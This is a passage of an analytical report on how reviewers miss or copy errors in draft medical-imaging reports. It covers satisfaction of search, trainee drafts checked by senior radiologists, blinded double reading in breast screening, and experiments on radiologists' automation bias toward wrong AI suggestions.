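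Psychologists have found the same effect in people with no medical training, for example when they search for the letter T among Ls. Experience seems to offer little protection. *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* (Adamo, Roque and colleagues, 2023) compared 34 people with breast imaging experience and 42 students as they looked for simulated lesions in computer-generated mammograms. Together, the two groups found 52.2% of lesions that appeared alone, but only 29.6% of the same lesions when they had already found another. The drop was almost identical in each group. However, the experienced readers could not zoom or adjust the contrast as they would at work, and they were no better than the students at finding single lesions, so the task may not have drawn on their skill.

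Some of the larger effects in this literature come partly from how researchers counted misses. People usually find the easier of two targets first, so a researcher who looks only at second targets has a sample with more difficult ones. People would miss more of these even if finding the first target had no effect. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, calculated how many second targets people should find if the first made no difference. When they applied this correction to two of their own data sets, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

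In the forest experiment, members of the public found 58.3% of the hard faces that appeared alone, and 46.2% of those in pictures where they found the obvious face first or found nothing else. Correcting for the way of counting lowers the expected rate from 58.3% to 55.4%, which accounts for about 3 of the 12 percentage points of difference. The chest X-ray experiments avoid this bias because they score the same abnormality in every reading, whatever order the reader found things in.

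The effect is also absent from some experiments. *How did I miss that?* found no strong sign of it when people searched for both specific objects and broad categories of object. *Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest* (Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues, 2013) reversed the usual arrangement and tested whether other abnormalities made 15 trainees miss lung nodules. The other abnormalities did not have this effect, possibly because the trainees found so few nodules even without them.

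### When the first finding comes from a machine

In most of these experiments the reader found the nodule unaided, whereas with a draft, someone or something else has already found it. Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007) come closest to that situation in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*. They gave 16 readers 57 chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. Whenever there was a nodule, a mark pointed to it. The readers thought these marks, which were always right, came from a computer, and they had to accept or reject each one before describing anything else.

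The readers were still worse at detecting the other abnormalities when there was a nodule, with an average ROC area of 0.65 instead of 0.68. So the effect still occurs when a machine makes the first find. But the marks did not clearly make it worse. The drop was about as large as in the earlier experiments without marks (P = 0.52 for the difference), and the readers' threshold was stricter, with borderline statistical significance (P = 0.052). Other differences between the experiments could have hidden an effect of the marks or created a false one.

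In the CT experiments by Schartz and colleagues, the trainees were much better at detecting nodules when the nodules were marked. They were no worse at detecting other abnormalities, and they found those sooner. A correct mark can reduce the effort a reader spends on one finding and leave more for the rest.

Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, tested what happens when a mark is wrong. They asked 163 people to find a T among Ls on a background that resembled breast tissue. Some saw no marks, while others saw red circles that sometimes surrounded the T and sometimes an L.

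| Circles | All Ts found | Ts found when the circle was on an L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | – |
| On the T in 75% of displays that had one | 78% | 42% |
| On the T in 25% of displays that had one | 67% | 62% |

Reliable circles helped people overall, but when one was in the wrong place, people found far fewer of the targets. This did not happen when the circles were unreliable. Satisfaction of search cannot fully explain the difference, because someone who rejected the circled L had not yet found anything. People seem to have searched the rest of the display less when they had learned to trust the circles, as we would expect from the research on complacency.

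### Where the comparison with drafts fails

The experiments suggest that if a draft correctly reports an obvious abnormality but omits a faint one, the reviewer will be somewhat less likely to add the faint one than if it were the only abnormality on the image. The reporting rate fell by 6.6 percentage points in the film experiments and by 5.6 in the digital experiment.

The draft causes only part of that fall, because a radiologist working alone would usually find the obvious abnormality too, and would then be prone to the same effect. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds a nodule in 80% of readings, and reports a pneumothorax on the same X-ray in 60% of readings when unaware of the nodule and 50% when aware of it. Without a draft, the radiologist reports the pneumothorax in 52% of readings (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 60%). With a draft that names the nodule every time, the figure is 50%. In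 this invented example, satisfaction of search lowers the reporting rate by 10 percentage points, but the draft lowers it by only 2.

The draft could do more damage in ways that the nodule experiments didn't test. Unlike a simulated nodule, it may state that the lungs are otherwise clear. It also gives the reviewer someone else's conclusion, which can lead to an alliterative error, in which a reader repeats an earlier reader's mistake. *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction* classifies over-reliance on an earlier report separately from satisfaction of search, but a reviewer's miss could involve both. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* gives an imagined example of this overlap. A radiologist stops searching once an AI system and an earlier ultrasound report agree on a lesion, and so misses signs of cancer in the other breast. The example is plausible,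 but it can't show how often this happens or which influence causes the miss.

Many faulty drafts fall outside the theory. If a draft describes a normal chest and omits the only abnormality, the reviewer has no first finding to be satisfied with. The missed pneumothorax at the start of this report is close to that case, because the draft described only the heart, the bones and a tube. The experiments would be relevant to such drafts only if attention to something harmless could have the same effect as finding a lesion. It may, because Adamo and colleagues cite work in which radiologists missed more abnormalities elsewhere on abdominal X-rays when an injected dye made certain areas stand out.

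A draft that names the second abnormality as well as the first can also have the opposite effect to the one the theory predicts. For example, *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* suggests that AI marks on liver CT scans may have kept radiologists from overlooking further tumours after they had found an obvious one. In such cases, satisfaction of search is a reason to use the AI, at least for the abnormalities it detects.

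The theory may apply more directly to the draft's own errors. A reviewer who corrects an obvious error in the first paragraph has found it unaided, like the readers in the nodule experiments, and may be less likely to notice a subtler one further down. To test this, researchers could plant the same subtle error in two copies of a draft, add an obvious error to one copy, and compare how often reviewers catch the subtle one. They would have to count by error, because counting by report would credit reviewers for catching the obvious error even if it led them to miss the subtle one.

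## Do senior doctors catch the errors in trainees' draft reports?

Hospitals used draft reports long before AI could write them. A trainee radiologist (or resident) reads a scan and writes a provisional report. A senior radiologist (a consultant in Britain, an attending in the United States) then checks it, changes it where necessary and signs it. This is the closest human precedent for checking an AI draft, and it is closer than the nodule experiments because the reviewer starts from a full written report.

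A senior doctor who checks a trainee's draft may repeat its mistakes. M. J. Smith described this danger in a 1967 book that also discussed satisfaction of search, and *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) credits Smith with the term "alliterative error". The second reader may miss the same abnormality or give too much weight to the same harmless finding. Smith thought this happened because readers tend to adopt the position of their peers. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* gives "satisfaction of report" as another name for the error.

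### How often senior doctors disagree with a draft

Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, studied three weeks of overnight reporting at a large hospital in Nottingham. Eleven residents reported 993 CT and MRI scans, and other doctors treated patients based on those reports. Consultants reviewed every report the next morning. They disagreed with 144 of them (14.5%), and in 56 cases (5.6%) the difference could have changed the patient's treatment. In 45 of those 56 cases, the resident had not mentioned the finding at all. A check of the patients' records two years later found no documented harm.

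The consultants therefore caught four serious omissions for every serious misinterpretation. The ratio among all serious errors could be higher if omissions are harder to catch.

Other hospitals report very different rates. Diagnostic Imaging describes a study of 153,420 after-hours readings in which attendings disagreed with 1.4%, while Dean and colleagues cite earlier studies that range from 2.0% to 15.1%. In 2008, Sistrom and Deitte published one of the larger data sets, which covers five years of after-hours head, neck and spine scans from the University of Florida. According to an editorial on their work, *What Factors Affect the Discrepancy Rate*, attendings disagreed with 3.91% of nearly 22,000 preliminary readings, and the disagreement was clinically significant in 0.86% of all the readings.

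These studies count a disagreement only when the attending notices one. If the resident and the attending both overlook a small bleed in the brain, the hospital records that they agreed. The studies therefore don't show that the residents were right 96% of the time or that the attendings caught all the residents' errors.

Recall that p is the share of drafts with an error, d the detection rate and i the share of cases in which the reviewer adds one. If we ignore differences of taste, then:

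recorded disagreement rate = pd + i

If i is zero, a disagreement rate of 3.91% could mean that residents erred in 4% of reports and attendings caught nearly all the errors, that residents erred in 10% and attendings caught 39% of the errors, or that residents erred in 20% and attendings caught about 20% of them. An attending who signed every report without reading it would have a disagreement rate of zero.

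To find p, someone has to read the scans again without seeing the first report. In *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans* (2015), eight experienced neuroradiologists read 119 scans, with two reading each scan without seeing each other's reports. In 15.1% of cases the reports contradicted each other or one left out a finding, and in another 9.2% they differed on a finding's location or severity. Most of these differences would not have affected treatment.

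Neuroradiologists who can see a colleague's report disagree with it less often than those who read the scan without it. Babiarz and Yousem (2012), in *Quality Control in Neuroradiology*, had colleagues review 1,000 earlier scans together with their reports. The reviewers disagreed with 12.4% of the reports, about half the rate in the blinded study, and 2.0% of the reports had a clinically significant discrepancy. We would expect this gap if seeing the first report made reviewers miss some of its errors. However, the two studies scored disagreements differently, and Babiarz and Yousem included MRI scans, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to the visible report.

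Researchers sometimes measure trainees' errors by assuming that the senior doctor's final report is correct. Verdone, Cardall and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting*, did this when they compared residents' drafts of breast imaging reports with the attendings' final versions and did not look at the images again. This method is reasonable for teaching residents to write as attendings do, but it cannot reveal an abnormality that neither doctor reported.

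### The checker matters too

Disagreement rates seem to depend on who checks the drafts, not only on the drafts' quality. Sistrom and Deitte tested whether six factors affected agreement: the resident, the attending, the type of scan, the part of the body, the month, and how far the resident had progressed. The attending was the strongest factor. Residents' agreement rates ranged from about 89% to 99%, but most of the differences between residents were not statistically significant after accounting for the other factors.

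However, the attending did not explain most of the variation in whether the two doctors agreed. All six factors together accounted for only roughly a tenth of it (adjusted R-square 0.11). Sistrom and Deitte suggested that the rest might come from the cases themselves or from error.

The editorial suggests an innocent explanation for the differences between attendings. They had to fill in a form about each report, and some may have recorded trivial omissions that others ignored, such as a harmless air pocket in the nose. They may also have differed in how closely they looked at the images. The editorial calls it implausible that the nine attendings really read scans differently, but cites no test of this.

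Studies of how attendings edit trainees' reports also leave open whether they catch the errors. In *Does Resident Report Modification Depend on Level of Attending?*, Gupta and Melenevsky (2014) examined 145 reports on bones and joints. Attendings with less than five years' experience made major changes to 26.9% of the reports they checked, while more experienced attendings did so for 11.5%. Gupta and Melenevsky attribute the difference to the confidence that comes with experience. Confident attendings might correctly leave good reports alone, or they might miss more errors, but nobody read the images a third time to find out.

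Workload may also affect how much attendings edit residents' drafts. AuntMinnie's *Can the editing process of residents' preliminary reports be improved?* describes 15,659 pairs of preliminary and final reports from a hospital in Philadelphia, where attendings who read more cases made fewer edits. This could be because busy attendings check less, or because attendings who edit less get through more cases.

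The number of words changed is a poor guide to how much a correction matters. *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* (Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues, 2020) tracked the changes to 78,625 reports at University Hospital Basel. Reviewers changed an average of 6.4 words per CT report but only 0.2 per X-ray report. "Right" and "left" were among the words they changed most often, and correcting one of these could stop a surgeon from operating on the wrong side.

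### Do checked drafts end up with more errors?

A hospital can also look at the errors that remain after sign-off. Nanapragasam, Bhatnagar and Birchall (2018), in *Trainee radiologist reports as a source of confirmation bias in radiology*, took the 100 most recent cases from a British neuroradiology department's discrepancy forum, a meeting where doctors discuss reports that turned out to be wrong. Trainees had drafted 18% of the department's reports, and consultants had written the other 82% alone. Yet 52 of the 100 errors were in reports that a trainee had drafted and a consultant had checked. The ratio of errors per report is:

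(52 ÷ 18) ÷ (48 ÷ 82) ≈ 4.9

A checked draft was therefore about five times as likely to reach the forum as a report a consultant wrote alone. This estimate is based on only 100 errors, so allowing for chance alone, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 7.

Nanapragasam and colleagues think confirmation bias is the likely cause. They suggest that a trainee's report leads the consultant to look for what it describes and overlook other things in plain view. Radiology Business quotes them calling the result a "salient reminder of the biasing effect" of a trainee's report. But they compared different scans, read by different people in different circumstances, so several other explanations are possible.

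One possible explanation is the time of day. Out-of-hours scans also made up 18% of the department's work, and they accounted for 36 of the 100 errors. If trainees mostly worked at night, tiredness or sicker patients might explain their share. But the time of day cannot be the full explanation. If it were, and trainees drafted all the out-of-hours reports and no others, their drafts would account for the same 36 errors. They accounted for 52, so at least 16 of the errors must have come from drafts that trainees wrote during normal hours.

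Trainees' inexperience cannot by itself explain extra omissions in checked reports, even though trainees make more mistakes than consultants. If a consultant reads each scan as carefully as if there were no draft, a bleed the trainee missed goes unreported only if the consultant misses it too, and the consultant would also have missed it when working alone. Checked reports should then contain no more omissions than consultants' own reports on equally difficult scans, however many findings trainees overlook. Trainees' omissions can raise the final error rate only if consultants search less thoroughly when they have a draft or are reluctant to contradict it.

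Consultants may miss errors in trainees' drafts because they read too quickly, rather than because the drafts bias them. A department that has trainees write drafts may expect consultants to spend less time on each scan, and a consultant who reads faster will miss more.

Trainees may also have had harder scans, and a discrepancy forum includes only the errors that someone discovers. *Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology* (Patel, Stanton and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar collection in an American department. Staff saved any error they came across to a shared folder, and in 19 months they collected 254 from about 75,000 scans. To find an error, somebody usually had to look at the images again or compare them with a later scan, so errors in outpatients who never came back were probably under-represented. If trainees in Newcastle drafted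 more reports on inpatients, whom doctors scan repeatedly and discuss in meetings, the trainees' errors would have come to light more often.

The size of the ratio is a reason to suspect selection or difficult cases. If the forum's cases were typical and consultants working alone made errors at the daily rate of 3% to 5% mentioned earlier, the checked reports would have an error rate of about 15% to 25%. Most studies find lower error rates than that in residents' drafts before anyone has corrected them, although those rates leave out the errors that both doctors miss.

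*Factors Associated With Neuroradiologic Diagnostic Errors* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2023) is a better test. It considered several possible causes at once, comparing 564 scans that had errors with 1,019 that did not, all from a single academic centre (*Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology*, Diagnostic Imaging). Errors were more common at weekends, on busy shifts and when the reading took longer, but Medical Xpress (2023) reports no association with whether a trainee took part.

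This makes it hard to believe that trainees' drafts generally have a fivefold effect, but it does not show that the drafts are harmless. Two careful readers should together miss fewer errors than one, so if reports with a trainee contain as many errors as reports without one, the second reader may have added little. Or the cases with a trainee may have been harder, and the trainee's help may have made up for that.

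*Trainees May Add Value to Patient Care by Decreasing Addendum Utilization* (2017) found a large difference in the opposite direction at a children's hospital. Doctors later added a correction or further information to 418 of 129,033 signed reports, and the odds of this were 12 times higher when no trainee had taken part. Trainees may have caught slips before the report was signed. But, as with a discrepancy forum, the count would not include an error that the trainee and the attending both missed unless somebody noticed it later.

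### When a trainee marks something harmless

These neuroradiology studies mostly concern missed findings. Mammograms can be used to test for false additions, because the reader has to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests, and most recalled women do not have cancer. Yee's *How do radiology residents affect mammography reads?* describes a 2016 study by Hawley and colleagues at Ohio State University. Six attendings read nearly 48,000 mammograms, some alone and some with a trainee who had already drafted a report and marked suspicious areas on the image.

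| | Attending alone | Attending with trainee |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 28,283 | 19,631 |
| Women recalled | 14.7% | 18.0% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The difference in cancers found was not statistically significant. The attendings recalled about 26 women per cancer found when they worked alone and about 35 when they worked with a trainee. Recall rose significantly for four of the six attendings, so the overall rise did not come only from cautious attendings doing more of the joint reading.

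Hawley and colleagues suggest that the trainee's report or marks swayed the attendings. But a trainee can also raise the recall rate without swaying the attending's judgment, by pointing out a spot that the attending had not noticed and then judges suspicious for themselves. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what the attending thought of the spot before learning that the trainee had marked it.

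### What another doctor's opinion does

In a study of 656 scans with delayed diagnoses, described by AuntMinnie, radiologists missed the diagnosis again on a later scan in 30% of cases. These may be alliterative errors, in which a radiologist repeats a mistake because they trusted the earlier report. But an abnormality that is hard to see the first time may also be hard to see the second time. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an experiment that varies the earlier opinion and keeps the case the same.

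*Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022) describes an experiment in which 149 specialist pathologists each examined 18 skin biopsies and placed them on a five-step scale from benign to invasive melanoma. At least a year later, they examined the same biopsies again. For a random selection of the biopsies, the researchers showed them another specialist's real diagnosis, which was always either more or less severe than the participant's own first answer. For the rest, the researchers told them that no earlier diagnosis was available.

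Specialists sometimes change their minds with no outside influence, so the biopsies without an earlier diagnosis serve as a baseline. Compared with that baseline, participants were 52% more likely to give a more severe diagnosis after seeing a more severe one, and 38% more likely to give a milder diagnosis after seeing a milder one. The pattern was similar among participants who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. Some participants abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one.

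The opinions were randomly assigned to participants, so the opinion must have caused the change. This is stronger evidence of alliterative error than any of the sign-off studies provide, but it concerns only interpretation. The participants knew which piece of skin to judge and only had to classify it, whereas a radiologist checking a draft also has to search for things the draft does not mention.

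### Second readers who can and cannot see the first opinion

Breast screening is closer to that task. In much of Europe, two experts examine every mammogram. Some second readers can see the first reader's decision, while others read blinded, with the decision hidden by the software. Both groups have to search the whole image, so comparing them shows how seeing the earlier decision affects the second reading.

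Cooper and colleagues made this comparison using records from 1,119,191 women at 43 English screening centres. The second reader was blinded for about a third of the women. The table shows the modelled chance that the second reader recalled a woman attending her first screening.

| First reader's decision | Second reader could see it | Second reader was blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 74.7% | 69.8% |
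| No recall | 2.32% | 2.33% |

In this study, when the first reader had recalled a woman, second readers who knew this were about 5 percentage points more likely to recall her too. When the first reader had seen nothing to worry about, knowing this made no apparent difference to the second reader's decision.

Second readers caught about as many of the cancers that first readers missed whether or not they were blinded. Among women whom the first reader did not recall, the programme found 0.80 cancers per 1,000 with blinded second readers and 0.84 with unblinded ones. The second row alone does not show this. Cancer is rare, and most women whom only the second reader recalls do not have it, so second readers could have overlooked more cancers without much change in their total number of recalls.

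The same counts give a rough detection rate. Some women whom the programme did not recall were diagnosed with cancer within three years. If both readers missed all of those cancers, second readers caught about 29% of the first readers' misses when blinded to the first decision and 30% when not. The true rates are probably higher, because some of the cancers may not have been visible at the screening. Either way, skilled second readers did not find many of the cancers, and hiding the first decision did not noticeably help. A researcher who studied only unblinded readers might have blamed the first reader's opinion for the 70% of misses they did not catch.

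The centres mostly chose for themselves whether to blind their readers, so differences between centres could distort these results, and there is evidence that they did. Second readers recalled 4.73% of women when blinded and 5.18% when not. First readers had no earlier decision to see, but they also recalled fewer women at the blinded readings (5.09% against 5.35%). More than half of the difference between blinded and unblinded second readers might therefore reflect the centres, their staff or their patients. First readers may also behave differently when they know that a colleague will see their decision.

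This explanation fits the table less well. If the blinded centres were simply more reluctant to recall women, their second readers should also have recalled fewer of the women the first reader had passed, but they did not. The model also allowed for differences between readers and between centres.

### Why the procedure for disagreements matters

In England, a case goes to arbitration when the two readers disagree, and a third reader or a group decides. A second reader who copies an unnecessary recall can therefore do harm, because the case may never reach arbitration. When second readers could see the first reader's decision, they agreed with about 49 more of every 1,000 recalls the first reader made at first screenings. Some centres sent agreed recalls to arbitration anyway, which would have undone part of the effect.

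In a Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues describe, the rule was different, and every woman whom either reader recalled went for further tests. The screening programme switched between blinded and unblinded reading each month, so differences between centres are a much less likely explanation. The table gives the outcomes in both countries.

| | England, unblinded | England, blinded | Netherlands, unblinded | Netherlands, blinded |
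|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 4.16% | 3.96% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Sensitivity | 82.6% | 82.4% | 75.5% | 83.1% |

In England, blinding the second reader was associated with fewer recalls, and sensitivity hardly changed. The programme found cancer in 0.88% of women with blinding and 0.86% without, a difference that could be due to chance. In the Netherlands, screening caught a clearly larger share of cancers when the second reader was blinded, but there were also more recalls and more false alarms.

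The most likely reason the Dutch recall rate was lower with unblinded reading is that second readers who saw a colleague's "no recall" became less willing to recall the woman themselves. Copied recalls cannot explain the result, because a woman recalled by the first reader went for tests whatever the second reader thought, so the rate could fall only if fewer women received a recall from either reader. Copying a "no recall" would be the opposite of the English pattern, and more dangerous, because it leaves cancers unfound.

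The two rules may have encouraged different behaviour. In England, a second reader who contradicted an all-clear was asking for a third opinion. In the Netherlands, doing so sent the woman for tests on one reader's judgement, so Dutch readers might reasonably have wanted more evidence before contradicting an all-clear. Neither study tested this explanation, and the countries also differed in how often they screened women and how readily they recalled them.

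When the Dutch researchers later asked a third reader to settle the disputed cases, the estimated sensitivity was 76% with blinding and 72.7% without. The advantage of blinding was no longer statistically clear. The third reader dismissed many false alarms, but also some real cancers that only one of the first two readers had spotted.

A consultant who signs a trainee's report usually has no arbitrator. If the consultant accepts a false addition or overlooks an omission, the error goes into the signed report. But the consultant outranks the trainee and can overrule the draft without asking anyone, which may make disagreement easier than between two equals in a screening programme.

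## What happens when an AI's suggestion about an image is wrong?

Researchers can't choose which scans a trainee misreads, so they don't know how the consultant would have read those scans alone. With software, they can show a radiologist the same image with and without an AI's opinion, and can choose cases on which that opinion is wrong. In most of these experiments, the AI gives marks, scores or one-word grades instead of written reports. A mark on healthy tissue corresponds to a false addition in a draft, and an unmarked cancer corresponds to an omission.

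Long before current AI, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on an image. Bernstein and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment in which Alberdi and colleagues gave mammograms to two groups of readers, only one of which had CAD. When the software had failed to mark a cancer, readers without CAD recognised it 46% of the time and readers with CAD only 21%. Differences between the two groups could explain part of that gap. Pesapane recalls in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that American hospitals adopted CAD widely, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the expected benefit. Readers with CAD may have found more of the marked cancers but missed more of the unmarked ones, though poor software could also explain the result.

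### Wrong grades

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists thought an AI had produced. The suggestion was right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group graded correctly:

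| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had more than 15 years' practice on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

These drops are larger than the harm the wrong suggestions did, because they also include the benefit of the right ones. If the inexperienced group would have graded 60% of the mammograms correctly alone, the right suggestions added 20 percentage points and the wrong ones removed 40. The group's actual accuracy without suggestions could be anywhere between 20% and 80%, because the radiologists never graded the mammograms without one.

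Inexperienced radiologists departed from about 20% of the AI's correct grades and at least 20% of its wrong ones. The second figure may be higher, since some radiologists may have replaced one wrong grade with another. So there is little sign that they could tell correct grades from wrong ones. Very experienced radiologists departed from 18% of the correct grades and at least 46% of the wrong ones.

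Over the 40 mammograms, the inexperienced group would have graded about 62% correctly and the very experienced group about 71%. The AI's suggestions alone were right 70% of the time, so the inexperienced group would have done better by copying every suggestion, and the very experienced group would have done only slightly worse.

Sánchez cautions against applying the percentages directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. A real system tends to fail on particular kinds of image, and its failures may be easier or harder to notice than ones researchers choose. The error rate was also high, at 30%, so the result could understate or overstate the harm. Radiologists who noticed several bad grades might have been more suspicious of the AI than they would be of a good product, but a product that was wrong this often would also do more damage in total.

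### Missed cancers and false alarms

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared how readers performed with and without a commercial AI. Ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then read the same cases with it six weeks later. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy cases in which it raised a false alarm. The AI was right in the other 32 cases.

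When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. In the 14 such cases, the median reader found ten cancers unaided and five or six with the AI. Surprisingly, when the AI had raised a false alarm, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so the median reader correctly cleared three healthy women unaided and five or six with the AI.

A weak false alarm might help a reader. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the software marked three areas. It scored two of them 35 out of 100 for suspicion and the third 10, the minimum for a mark to be displayed. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall on their own, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured readers about a spot that had worried them. If so, they were following the AI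 in these cases too, but it led them to the correct decision.

A stricter decision threshold in the second round would produce the same two results, whatever the AI displayed. Since the unaided round always came first, practice or memory of the cases could have changed the threshold. Practice alone seems unlikely to have made experienced readers miss four or five more cancers out of 14, but the order of the rounds leaves the size of the AI's effect uncertain.

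The mix of cases was also far from normal. Two thirds were cancers, and the AI was wrong on nearly half. In an editorial described by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe, who led the early experiments on rare targets, estimated that about 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have cancer. Readers who saw cancer so much more often in the study may have recalled women more readily than usual, which could partly explain why they cleared so few healthy women unaided. However, the researchers had also chosen cases that were difficult for the AI, and these may have been difficult for people too.

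The more often the AI misses a cancer, the more this loss matters in a clinic. If the AI missed one cancer in ten and readers lost 32 percentage points of sensitivity on those, they would have to gain about 3.6 points on the other nine to find as many cancers as before. Gains of that size are possible. Pesapane describes a study, published a week after the one by Taib and colleagues, in which AI brought the cancer detection rate of general radiologists closer to that of breast specialists.

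### Where the readers looked

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. On false alarms, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with the AI and 0.56 without it. The researchers' abstract gives this second result for false alarms, as does Hall's news report (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, but AuntMinnie's news report gives it for missed cancers.

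Hall quotes the researchers as saying that reduced search effort led to the missed cancers. The gaze figures only weakly support this. The difference in fixation rate amounts to less than one fixation over a 25-second reading, the typical length when no marks were visible. A total count of fixations also can't show whether readers skipped the part of the breast that held the cancer or looked at it and dismissed it, as radiologists did with abnormalities in the nodule experiments.

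In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists with AI support were more accurate, and that they looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. The experiment had 12 radiologists and 150 cases, half of them with cancer, according to Technology Networks. Gommers and colleagues call this search more efficient, which is fair when the AI marks the right place. But if the AI misses a cancer, the same habit would draw the radiologist's eyes away from the tumour.

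Marks do not always narrow a reader's search. In a pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, readers who saw boxes around suspected lesions reached the lesions sooner but took longer overall and covered more of the lungs. Readers can use the time a mark saves to look elsewhere or to finish early. The trainees in the CT experiments by Schartz and colleagues seem to have looked elsewhere.

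### Do readers trust an AI more than a colleague?

A wrong opinion from a colleague might mislead a radiologist as much as one from an AI. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. Four radiologists acted as second readers of mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Each second reader saw boxes drawn by a first reader and could accept them, dismiss them or add new ones. The first reader was sometimes an AI and sometimes one of five other radiologists, but the boxes looked the same. The researchers independently randomised whether to tell the second reader which it was.

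The table covers all 1,760 readings, each of one breast.

| First reader's result | Readings | What the second reader changed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | Found it in 20 (38%) |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | Removed it in 193 (49%) |
| Correctly marked a cancer | 316 | Dismissed it in 13 (4%) |
| Correctly found nothing | 998 | Added a false alarm in 55 (6%) |

Second readers corrected 213 of the first readers' 446 errors (48%) and introduced 68 new ones. They found 20 cancers that the first reader had missed but dismissed 13 that the first reader had marked, a net gain of only 7. The rates are approximate because these counts imply more first-reader errors than the accuracy figures Sossavi and colleagues report separately for the AI and the radiologists.

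Second readers were more likely to correct a wrong first reading if it came from the AI. In a statistical model that controlled for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI gave the first reading. Sossavi and colleagues take this as a sign that radiologists examine AI opinions more critically, contrary to the usual worry about automation bias.

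But the AI's errors may have been easier to correct. Most of the effect came from false alarms, and many of the AI's false alarms were on harmless features. Second readers removed 63% of its false alarms on large, benign calcifications, but only 21% of those on benign masses, which look more like tumours. An analysis that treats all wrong readings alike cannot show whether second readers were more critical of the AI or its mistakes were more obvious. A better test would give second readers identical wrong boxes and vary only who the boxes were attributed to.

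The disclosure result is closer to that test. Sossavi and colleagues report that second readers corrected an error in 13.6% of cases when they did not know who had read first, and in 19.1% when they did. These percentages and their significance test fit 60 and 84 corrections in two groups of 440 readings. First readers made only 446 errors in the whole study, so the groups must include readings with nothing to correct, which is why the percentages are so far below the 48% detection rate. Although they are not detection rates, they still mean that disclosure raised the number of corrections by about 40%.

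That suggests that knowing a suggestion came from an AI made second readers more willing to overrule it. They had good reason to be critical, since they had read a summary of the AI's accuracy and common failures before starting, and the researchers had set its threshold so that it found about as many cancers as the human readers but raised more false alarms. Working alone, the AI had a specificity of 71.5%, against 84.5% for the radiologists. Disclosure could make readers less willing to overrule an AI with a better reputation.

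Second readers' scrutiny did not make up for the AI's extra false alarms. The final decision was correct in 80.8% of readings when the AI went first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. At a realistic cancer rate, 208 women per 1,000 would be recalled with the AI first, compared with 168 with a radiologist first. The AI-first readings also found a smaller share of the cancers, 85.2% instead of 90.7%, even though the AI alone was nearly as sensitive as the human first readers. Some of that loss came from second readers dismissing 13 cancers that the AI had marked, whereas they dismissed none that a human first reader had marked.

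Distrust of AI cannot fully explain those dismissals, because in six of the 13 the second reader did not know that the AI had drawn the box. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the tumours were subtle, that boxes of the wrong size failed to draw attention to them, or that too many false alarms had tired the readers. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI, though the main result is unfavourable to the product.

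### Experience

Beginners follow false alarms more readily in some tasks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested nine radiologists on 20 brain scans. A commercial AI had falsely flagged an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst, on half of the scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with the AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. They used the AI for half of the scans in each session, so practice could not favour either condition, unlike in the study by Taib and colleagues.

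The three least experienced radiologists, all trainees, rated the falsely marked arteries as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. They recommended a follow-up MRI 9 times without the AI and 21 times with it. The three most experienced radiologists rated the arteries as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

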